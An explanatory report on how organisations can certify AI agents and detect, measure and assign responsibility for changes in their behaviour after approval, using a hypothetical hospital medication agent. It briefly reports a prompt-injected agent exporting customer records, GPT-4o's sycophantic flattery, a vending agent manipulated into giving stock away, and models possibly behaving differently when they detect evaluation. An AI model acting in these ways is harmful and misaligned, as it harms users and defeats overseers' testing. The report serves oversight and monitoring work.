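# Accountability and sanctions when a certified AI agent's behaviour has changed

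## Why a valid credential does not show that an agent still behaves as approved

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, without a person approving each step. The tools are ordinary computer functions such as searching a database, sending a message or making a payment. An organisation that wants to use an agent gives it a credential, which is the key, token or digital certificate that proves which agent is acting and opens systems to it. The organisation may also want a certification: a judgement by a regulator, an outside body or an internal reviewer that the system met stated requirements when they assessed it. (The vocabulary is unfortunate. A digital certificate identifies a piece of software, while the certificate that follows a certification records somebody's finding about how well it worked.)

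An agent's credential can remain valid after the agent has stopped behaving as it did during review. Someone then has to establish what changed, decide whether the approval still holds, restrict the agent if necessary, and determine who is accountable for the change.

A hypothetical hospital uses an agent to review patients' medication and flag dangerous drug combinations. The hospital approved the agent in January, after a test in which it missed 2% of them. The supplier then updated the underlying model, and by June the agent misses 4%. It still catches 96%, so a pharmacist reading its daily output could easily fail to notice the change. The agent opens patient records with the same key as before, and nobody has withdrawn the January certificate.

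### Identity, access and behaviour

When the medication agent requests a patient's record, the records system checks that the agent's key is genuine, has not expired or been cancelled, and covers this kind of record. It does not check the agent's miss rate, so the key works in June as it did in January.

Security engineers divide credential checks into authentication (which agent is this?) and authorization (what may it access?). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that authentication does not guarantee authorization, since an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly adds a third question, whether the agent still behaves like the system that was approved for access.

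Surapani and colleagues review the main types of credential, which differ in how much they prove. A static API key is a secret string that a program sends with its request. It proves only that the sender has the key, so the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. An OAuth token lets a program act for a user without having the user's password, but a permission to send email usually does not specify the recipient or the purpose. A workload identity shows which running program is calling, but not on whose behalf. Some tokens also require the caller to prove control of a secret key, which makes a stolen token harder to reuse but does not show whether the model chose the tool for a purpose that anyone authorised. The review recommends combining several of these credentials with a record of who delegated what to whom. Even the full combination would describe identity,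 permission and task, but would not include a miss rate.

Standards bodies are working on questions of agent identity and access. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to a concept paper on these questions that NIST, the US standards agency, released in February 2026. Better credentials would help establish which agent did something and under whose authority, but they would not solve the hospital's problem in June.

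A certification covers an agent's behaviour only at a particular date. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for profiling AI systems through repeated tests, identifies gradual change as the main danger for agents. It describes users, organisations and regulators continuing to rely on an outdated profile.

The O'Reilly article gives a hypothetical example of a company that deploys a research agent to analyse market trends and draft internal briefs. In the review before launch, the agent uses approved data sources, signals uncertainty when a question is ambiguous, and attributes its material properly, so the company issues its credentials. Six weeks later, the agent sends a growing share of its queries through secondary search services that it did not originally use. It gives confident answers to ambiguous questions. Its citations are still accurate, but its briefs increasingly leave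 out conflicting evidence that it would have included at launch. The agent still passes every credential check, and nobody has broken in or altered the model.

This is an illustration. The article names no company and gives no data, so it cannot show how often this happens or whether six weeks is a realistic interval. It does show why the failure would be hard to notice, since each brief could look right on its own.

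The article also concedes that some change is legitimate adaptation to working conditions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly treats an observed change in behaviour as candidate evidence that does not automatically withdraw the assurance already given. A valid credential therefore does not show that the behaviour is unchanged, and whether a change ends the certification depends on legal tests as well as on measurement.

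### Five sources of change

Solicitors Journal lists the objective, prompts, memory, data, tools and credentials among an agent's parts, and notes that altering one can change the legal and operational risk even if the model stays the same. Where a change began matters for accountability, because different people will have made or failed to prevent different changes.

The most direct source of change is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. Its staff can alter the agent's prompts (the standing instructions the model receives with each task), tools or settings. Adding a tool is the clearest case. If reviewers approved an agent to read a calendar and it later gains access to email or payments, it can do things they never considered.

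Small edits to prompts and settings can also change how an agent behaves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in the spring of 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut long waits. On 26 March it released an update with a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, discarded the agent's earlier reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. On 16 April the company added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality from this instruction, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. Customers who used the models directly through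 Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

An edit can also take effect without authorisation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process for prompts.

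The supplier of the foundation model, the general-purpose AI model on which the agent is built, is often a third party and can also change the agent by changing that model. This happened to the medication agent. The hospital's change log might be blank for the whole period because the hospital changed nothing.

An agent that keeps notes or long histories of past exchanges uses them in later decisions, so its behaviour can also change without anyone releasing a new version. This kind of change is called behavioural drift. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 documented incidents and found accumulated behavioural drift in 56 of them, about 8%. The agent was highly autonomous in 13 of the 56. The incidents were reported to two public databases, and the researchers do not treat the figures as rates of failure in use. They also define drift somewhat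 differently, as a departure over repeated interaction from the agent's role or from what its user currently wants.

An agent's performance or behaviour can change because its surroundings change, even if the agent itself does not. Suppose the hospital begins prescribing a medicine that was absent from the January test. The agent's miss rate could rise even though its model, prompt and tools are identical to those the hospital approved. Surapani and colleagues describe another case, in which the operator of an outside tool server rewrites the descriptions of its tools. Agents choose tools by reading those descriptions, so the change can widen the range of actions open to the agent without the deployer adding any code.

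Finally, someone may manipulate the agent's inputs. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the agent then uses its legitimate access for the attacker's purpose. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a financial firm's reconciliation agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request phrased as routine administration. Checking the agent's identity would have been little help, since it was the right agent.

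These sources of change overlap in practice. O'Reilly cites Project Vend, an Anthropic experiment in which an AI system ran a shop, as a case of drift from accumulated context with no attacker involved. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks and went broke. They report that customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock. This was probably part drift and part manipulation, and an investigator assigning responsibility would need the conversation records to determine how much of each.

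### Two products that changed under the same name

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic than the one it replaced. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

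OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked useful alone but did harm together. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the standard tests generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. It expected the difference to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. By its own count, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. A reviewer who approved "GPT-4o" in summer 2024 would therefore have approved a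 model whose behaviour kept changing under the same name.

Anthropic's case, from August and September 2025, is odder because nobody had set out to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes weeks of degraded answers to three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude. From 5 August, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8% at first, went to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. A routine change in how traffic was distributed on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people fared much worse than the averages suggest. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.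 The third, in the software that translates Claude's code for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two organisations could therefore have approved the model under the same name and received different behaviour on the same day, depending on where they bought it. Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown the problem.

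Both accounts come from the companies concerned and describe general products, with no certification involved. They are still strong evidence that behaviour can change while a credential stays valid. Neither company had an obvious reason to exaggerate its own failure, and a customer's key would have kept working throughout. The accounts also suggest that repeating the original tests may not be enough to find a change, so detection needs separate methods.

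### Accountability, liability and sanction

Once someone has found a change in an agent's behaviour, "responsible" can mean at least three things. An accountable party has to explain what happened and answer for it. A liable party has to compensate someone for a loss. An agent, firm or person subject to sanctions can be restricted or penalised for its conduct by someone with the power to do so.

In the medication agent example, accountability, compensation, punishment and loss of access can arise separately. Suppose that pharmacists caught every additional miss and no patient was harmed. The hospital's managers would still have to account for why an agent with twice the approved miss rate was reviewing prescriptions, but there would be no injured patient to compensate. If a patient had been harmed, a court might order the supplier or the hospital to pay compensation without necessarily punishing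 anyone. A regulator might penalise a supplier that concealed the update even if the pharmacists had caught every additional miss. The hospital could cut off the agent's access immediately, before anyone had worked out who was at fault.

Accountability depends most on records. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three. When an agent's behaviour has changed, tracing an action to a person is not enough, because the person who delegated the task may have had nothing to do with the change. In the hospital's case, the supplier made the update and can be asked what it tested beforehand. The hospital kept the agent running from January to June and has to say what it did during that time to check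 that the 2% still held.

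## Writing a certification that can be checked later

To find out in June whether the medication agent still misses only 2% of dangerous drug combinations, the hospital needs to know how many combinations the reviewers tested in January, which ones they were, and which version of the model was running. If the file holds only a signed statement that the agent performed well, an investigator has nothing to compare the June results with.

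A certification that can be checked later has to contain a baseline and approved limits. The baseline is the behaviour reviewers measured at the time. The approved limits are the tasks, conditions, tools and error rates within which the certification holds. The baseline and limits need separate entries because they can differ. For example, a hospital might measure a miss rate of 2% and decide to tolerate 3%.

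### Recording the system and its test results

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers should certify a deployment, meaning one agent as one organisation has set it up. A vendor's test results cannot show what a customer has connected the product to. The paper's description of a deployment covers the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, tools, credentials, hosting, the accountable owner, and the date this arrangement was in force.

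A certification can easily leave out the software around the model. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank of an agent that screened new customers. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A record of the model version alone would not have helped investigators find this fault.

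Reviewers also need the whole prompt as it stood, because edits to it interact. Anthropic found that its 100-word limit on Claude Code's answers hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and removed it after four days. Reviewers need to know the exact software build too. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's internal testing missed the spring faults partly because staff were using different builds from customers. A hospital that tests a supplier's demonstration version could miss faults for the same reason.

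The GPT-4o updates showed that a model's behaviour can change under the same name, and perhaps even under the same dated version label. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) raises the question of whether an endpoint (the address to which a customer's software sends its requests) still labelled "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" has the same configuration that somebody evaluated last month. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints for more than four months found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Two of the hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A hospital that relies on an outside model should therefore get the supplier's written commitment to announce changes, but should not assume that the supplier will announce all of them.

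An error rate should be reported with the number of cases tested. If the hospital tested 200 known dangerous combinations and the agent missed four, the measured rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5% (the 95% confidence interval). A June rate of 4% would fall inside that range. With 40 misses in 2,000 cases, the range narrows to 1.5% to 2.7%, and 4% falls outside it, although a proper comparison would also allow for the uncertainty in June's figure.

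The record should also list what nobody tested. Tuan and Sanyal propose a "Trust Certificate" that would require tests of at least 95% of the rules that apply to an agent. In their pilot, the best of four methods for generating tests covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. A high pass rate on those tests would be no evidence that an agent meets the remaining requirements. The pilot did not try out the certificate itself, which is still only a design.

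### The Agent Reliability Profile

The Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose is the most detailed of these designs. They circulated it for comment in September 2026 as a working draft, with authors from MLCommons, a non-profit, and a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. Each Profile makes one claim, that an agent works reliably within a stated boundary. For a deployment *D*, they write the boundary as

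S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is how much the agent does without a person, O is the setting in which it works, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The issued Profile adds the evidence, a set of pass-or-fail conditions, the rules on validity, and the identity of the issuer.

Each part of the boundary can be shown to be false, which makes the claim useful in a later dispute. The claim about actions is false if the agent's permissions allow a prohibited action. The claim about controls is false if a documented control is missing from the running system. Suppose a bank states that a person approves every important action. If the logs show staff accepting whatever the agent proposes, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

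One worked example is an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime. It may read case data, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it is not allowed to close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. The claim covers only two patterns of suspicious transactions. A single invented fact in a drafted narrative breaches one of the pass-or-fail conditions, however well the agent performs on average.

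A Profile can end on a set date or because of an event. In the worked examples, it is valid for one month or until a material change to the model, the tools or the controls, whichever comes first. The events go on a machine-readable invalidation list so that software can check each recorded change against it. Typical entries are a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a model change that could alter the tested behaviour. Some changes void the Profile, while others require only a partial retest.

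Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a bank's payments agent. The bank's list includes updates to the vendor's model, so after such an update the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee learns of the suspension that day. This works if the bank knows about the new version. But the medication agent's supplier could change the model without telling the hospital, leaving no recorded change for the software to match. A footnote in the draft suggests an alternative in which the Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. This would suit the hospital better because the certification would run out even if nobody noticed a change.

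Many banks build their agents on a shared platform. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, Eliza. If such a platform gave its agents overly broad access, all of them would have the same fault, and a separate review of each agent could miss it. The draft therefore gives the platform its own Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do, a claim that would be disproved if even one agent exceeded the ceiling.

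Each agent's Profile then includes the platform's controls by reference. If the platform's engineers change those controls, the agent's Profile rests on evidence about controls that may no longer exist, even though the agent itself has not changed. A material change to the platform therefore voids the platform's Profile and every Profile that depends on it.

The draft is not entirely consistent here, because it also requires platforms to map which components depend on which, so that updating a component invalidates only the Profiles that depend directly on it. A bank could reconcile the two rules by voiding every Profile when a control common to all agents changes, and only the affected Profiles when a single tool changes. On a platform with thousands of agents, the narrower rule seems necessary, because staff would probably start renewing Profiles without reviewing them if every update voided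 them all.

The strength of a Profile as evidence depends on whether the agent was tested and by whom. At Level 1 the institution compiles its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does so. The overall level is the lowest level reached by any of the four parts of the boundary. A Level 1 Profile is evidence of what the institution believed it had deployed, which may help to establish who knew what, but it gives no measured baseline. The pilots have not yet taken place, and the first planned trial will test only whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

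### Certificates with an expiry date and grounds for revocation

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes something closer to a licence. An authority would score a deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and would approve it only if every score reached a threshold. The certificate would list the permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date and a hash of the evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered, so anyone checking later could tell if a hospital had replaced its January test results in June.

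The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, regulators changed the thresholds, or the system changed "beyond its approved scope". The last ground is much less precise than an invalidation list, so a supplier could argue that a new model doing the same task is still within scope.

The scoring rule also needs correcting. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires it to be at or above the threshold, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Other passages treat a falling risk score as a deterioration, so higher values of both scores were presumably meant to indicate less harm. The design is the work of a single author and has not been piloted. Testing it on even one real system would probably have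 exposed the error.

### Tying the certification to configuration or to behaviour

The simplest way to check whether a system still matches what reviewers approved is to compare its components. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) built and tested a certificate that names the model version and contains a hash of the agent's tools. When the agent requests access, the receiving system recomputes the hash and refuses if it differs. The basic check takes about 97 microseconds. In trials with chains of 5 to 20 agents, Zhou's system detected all seven staged attacks without a false alarm.

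Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, goes further. It proposes a hash that covers the model, the surrounding software, the list of tools and the deployment settings, and any mismatch would block the action. This is one person's untested proposal, which the Board published along with other responses.

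A matching hash does not cover everything that can change an agent's behaviour. Zhou deliberately excludes an agent's memories and its users' preferences because they change all the time, so an agent whose behaviour drifts as its notes accumulate would keep a valid certificate. For tools whose code is secret, the hash covers only the published name, version and interface, so the owner could rewrite the tool without changing the hash. The medicines that doctors prescribe are not part of the configuration either. Conversely, correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt changes its hash, just as rewriting the prompt does. A rule that blocks the medication agent at every mismatch could therefore deprive pharmacists of useful warnings over a harmless edit.

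*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity scheme meant to cover behaviour as well. An agent's owner declares its "algorithmic fingerprint", which includes a hash of the model and a version number. Others measure its "behavioural fingerprint" over a period, using properties such as response time and the share of requests it refuses. The measurements are necessary because the owner keeps the model secret after deployment, so outsiders cannot recompute its hash.

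One paper gives the invented example of a trading agent that normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds is 80 above normal, so the system alerts the owner. A deviation of 30 milliseconds would not trigger an alert.

The scheme has not been implemented, but it has been proved to detect a swapped model whenever at least one monitored measure moves beyond its tolerance. The proof is sound but limited, because the hard part is choosing measures that will move. If the medication agent's new model matched the old one's speed and refusal rate, its miss rate could double without an alert.

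Related methods work in practice. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents Stability Monitor, which repeatedly samples a model's answers and looks for shifts in them. Its developers validated it on several types of real change and found large differences in stability between providers of what is nominally the same model. However, a shift in the answers does not show whether the agent has become worse at its task.

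For that, the hospital has to measure the miss rate itself, which is expensive. Pharmacists must assemble cases with known answers, because a missed interaction looks the same as a safe prescription in daily use. Rerunning old cases and comparing the wording of the answers is unreliable for some models. Zhou measured how closely nine models reproduced their own output from the same input, and scores ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5.

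It is better to use both configuration and measured behaviour. A change in configuration is easy to detect and should prompt a retest. The hospital should use measured behaviour to decide whether the agent is still within its limits, and should take measurements on a schedule even when the configuration appears unchanged.

### The medication agent's certification

On that basis, the hospital's January certification might look like this. All the entries are invented.

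| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and software | Supplier's model, version of 8 January; agent software, build 3.1; hosted by the supplier |
| Prompt and settings | Full text on file, with its hash |
| Tools | Read medication records; search the interaction database; add a flag to the pharmacist's list |
| Actions | May flag a combination; may not change, approve or cancel a prescription |
| Operating conditions | Adult inpatients; medicines on the hospital's January list; a pharmacist checks every prescription |
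| Baseline | Missed 40 of 2,000 known dangerous combinations: 2% (95% interval 1.5% to 2.7%) |
| Error limit | 3% missed, in quarterly tests on 2,000 new cases chosen in the same way |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist, by name |
| Validity | 15 January to 14 July |
| Changes that require a retest | New model version, software build or prompt; new medicines on the list |
| Events that end it | A tool that can alter prescriptions; use for children; a miss rate whose whole 95% interval is above 3% |

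The quarterly tests use new cases because a supplier that knew the old ones could tune the agent to pass them. The hospital could also approve some changes in advance, as the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, does for manufacturers.

If the certificate had stated only that the agent "identifies dangerous interactions with a high degree of accuracy" and that the hospital would "monitor it appropriately", the supplier could reasonably argue that catching 96% of dangerous interactions in June was a high degree of accuracy. The chief pharmacist could also reasonably argue that reading the daily output was appropriate monitoring. Anyone who penalised either of them would be inventing the standard after the event.

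The hospital could still switch the agent off as a precaution, but it would struggle to defend a longer suspension. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on when online platforms may refuse certified agents, recommends that refusals rest on evidence and be open to review. Emergency suspensions should have a time limit and logged technical reasons. Where the risk is disputed or fixable, there should be notice, a chance to correct the fault, and an appeal. Whoever heard the appeal would need a limit to compare the evidence with.

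The table supplies one. If the agent misses 80 of 2,000 cases in June, the 95% interval runs from 3.2% to 5.0%, entirely above the 3% limit. A result of 3.2% would be harder to judge because its interval would include the limit. Saparning would count such uncertainty against a safety-critical system by requiring the pessimistic end of the interval to pass. That rule is sensible for granting or renewing approval, when patients bear the risk of a mistake. For a penalty, uncertainty should instead count in favour of whoever would be punished. The hospital might therefore reasonably refuse to renew the certification on a result that would not justify punishing anyone.

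The table requires a retest after a new model version, but a supplier that updates the model without telling the hospital has broken its contract only if notice was a term of the purchase.

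## Detecting and proving that behaviour has changed

The hospital cannot rely on the supplier's version names to find out whether the medication agent's model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers publish and found that none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests is the one described in the provider's safety evaluations. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which may discourage outside testing. The hospital should therefore include a right to test in its contract.

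It can then rerun the certification tests, have pharmacists review live cases, or compare the agent's pattern of activity with January's.

### Rerunning the certification tests

The January certificate requires a quarterly test on 2,000 new cases with known answers. This is the most direct way to detect a change because it produces the same kind of figure as the baseline. But if the supplier updated the model the week after the April test, the agent could miss cases at twice the approved rate until the July test.

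A higher miss rate could also mean that the new cases were harder. The best way to find out is to run the January version and the current version on the same cases. If both miss 4%, the cases are harder. If the January version still misses 2%, the agent has changed. This test is possible only if somebody has kept the January version. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the contract probably needs another clause requiring the supplier to keep it.

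Tests miss faults they do not check for, and OpenAI's launch tests did not check for sycophancy. They also miss faults that appear only in live use, such as drift from months of accumulated notes. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that this raises the suspicion that the models act differently in tests. The hospital could reduce this risk by mixing test cases for fictitious patients in with ordinary prescriptions.

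### Reviewing live cases

Pharmacists can also review a random sample of live prescriptions. They should judge each one before seeing the agent's answer, because people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny, as Wang and colleagues note from earlier research. The sample has to include prescriptions that the agent passed as safe, because a review of its warnings alone would find false alarms but no missed combinations.

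The number of cases needed depends on the size of the change and on how often the hospital is willing to be wrong. Suppose it treats the 2% baseline as exact and wants to detect a rise to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula:

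n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ the higher rate. The two z values come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two risks of error: 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.842 for a 20% risk of missing the change. For the medication agent:

n = [ (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196) / 0.02 ]² ≈ 391

In 391 cases, an agent with a 2% miss rate would miss about eight combinations, and one with a 4% rate would miss about 16. The hospital would raise the alarm at 13 misses. The formula uses a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers of misses, and the handbook's correction for this adds 1/0.02, or 50 cases, bringing the total to 441.

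In practice the task is larger. January's 2% was itself an estimate from 2,000 cases, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the number of cases needed from 391 to about 530. Each case must also be a prescription that really contains a dangerous combination. If one prescription in 20 does, pharmacists would have to review about 7,800 to find 391 cases, which would take 650 hours at five minutes per prescription. Pharmacists also make mistakes. Much lower failure rates, such as those expected in industrial control, take far more cases to prove.

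### Comparing patterns of activity

The hospital can monitor some of the agent's behaviour without knowing the right answers. It can record how often the agent uses each tool, refuses a task, escalates a case to a pharmacist or states high confidence, and compare these frequencies with January's. A simple measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of cases in category i in January and June. D is 0 if the shares are the same in both months and 1 if no category has cases in both.

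Suppose that in January the agent flagged 4.9% of prescriptions, escalated 6% as uncertain and passed 89.1%. In June it flags 4.8%, escalates 3% and passes 92.2%. D is then ½ × (0.001 + 0.030 + 0.031), or 0.031. The hospital would want to know why escalations have halved.

The doubled miss rate barely affects this result. If one prescription in 20 is dangerous, a rise in misses from 2% to 4% lowers the share of flagged prescriptions only from 4.9% to 4.8%. If escalations had stayed the same, D would be 0.001, and the same sample-size formula gives roughly 286,000 prescriptions for the hospital to detect the change. The method also detects harmless changes, such as an updated agent searching the interaction database twice instead of once without performing any worse.

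Even an unchanged agent produces slightly different frequencies each month, so the hospital needs to know how large a distance chance could produce. It can find out with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the pooled cases from both months, splits them into two groups and measures the distance between the groups each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

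*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* applies this test to the probabilities a model assigns to the possible first words of its answer. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one word or word fragment, and compare the average probabilities over time. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a 100-question algebra test. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Like Stability Monitor, the method works best as a cheap alarm that prompts a test on cases with known answers.

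### The cost of testing every week

A hospital worried about unannounced updates might run the 391-case test every week. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so with new cases each week, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if the agent never changes. *ACTIS* (2026) describes this as the peeking problem, in which the chance of a false alarm approaches 1 as a fixed-sample test is repeated. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may well ignore a real one. A stricter weekly test could hold the year's risk to about 5%, but it would need about 900 cases a week.

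A sequential test avoids this by keeping one running score. For the medication agent, the score starts at 1. Each missed combination doubles it, because a miss is twice as likely at a 4% rate as at 2%. Each combination caught multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, which lowers it slightly. After n cases with k misses, the score is

E = 2ᵏ × (0.96/0.98)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The hospital raises the alarm if E reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) sets out Ville's inequality, the result behind this threshold. If the agent still misses 2%, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks and whenever it stops. After 400 cases, E is about 24 if the agent has missed 16, enough to raise the alarm, and about 0.08 if it has missed eight. If the miss rate is 4% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 400 cases on average,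 about as many as a single fixed test needs.

Researchers already use sequential tests on AI systems. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes Stability Monitor, which accumulates its evidence this way. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to the successive steps of an agent's run so that a run likely to fail can be flagged before it ends.

The score falls while the agent performs well, so later deterioration takes longer to detect. After 1,000 cases at 2%, the score would be about 0.002, and an agent that then deteriorated to 4% would handle about 1,200 more cases before the alarm. The hospital could restart the score each quarter and raise the threshold to 80, which divides the 5% risk equally among the four quarters.

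The guarantee can also fail if misses come in clusters. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for inspecting products, assumes that faults occur independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that dependence between an agent's outcomes can invalidate the test even when the average failure rate is right. For example, one new medicine that the medication agent does not recognise could cause ten misses in a week. The hospital could count repeated misses of the same drug pair as one miss.

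*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses sequential tests to certify that a system is reliable, rather than to detect change. In a check of the software, a certificate, once issued, stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures. The earlier evidence justified the certificate, but a hospital relying on it would need a separate test for later deterioration.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes combining 12 measures of behaviour into one Agent Stability Index:

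ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

Each letter is the average of three measures, which run from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. C covers the consistency of responses, T the use of tools, and I the coordination between agents. B covers the length of answers, new kinds of error, and how often people have to intervene. Several of the measures are statistical distances of the kind described above. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and declares drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

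Rath simulated the drift in this study rather than observing it in working agents. The simulation covered 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring, with the first 20 interactions of each as the baseline. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks successfully and needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 87.3% and 0.31 for stable systems.

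These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often real agents drift. The paper is sometimes unclear about this, for instance when its list of limitations mentions data from "enterprise applications in financial services". The 56 documented cases that Wang and colleagues found are better evidence that drift happens, although they don't give a rate either. Rath's result is also partly circular. Human intervention is one of the index's 12 measures, so systems with a low index will tend to have more interventions by definition.

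The index would be a poor alarm for the medication agent because new kinds of error are only one of three measures in a group with a weight of 0.20. If that measure fell to zero while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. The hospital would do better to set a separate alarm for the miss rate.

### Why monitoring is hard after deployment

In a March 2026 report for NIST (AI 800-4), Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to catalogue the problems people face in monitoring AI systems in use, along with open questions. They did not recommend particular methods.

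The hospital would recognise several of the problems. Correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for action, and one asked how to detect when a model has become "stale". Logs are scattered across systems, and because they can contain private information, the people who need to examine them may not be allowed to. Nobody had settled how often to monitor, who should do it, or who should act on a finding. The January certificate settles some of this for the medication agent by setting a baseline, a limit, a schedule and an owner. It does not supply the pharmacists' time or give the hospital access to the supplier's logs.

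Even a hospital that knows about an update may be unable to tell what changed. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the term for cases where expert users cannot explain why the same input now produces a different output. They imagine a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After the hospital upgrades its scanners, the provider retrains the system on newer cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the recommendations change for some elderly patients and flip more often in borderline cases.

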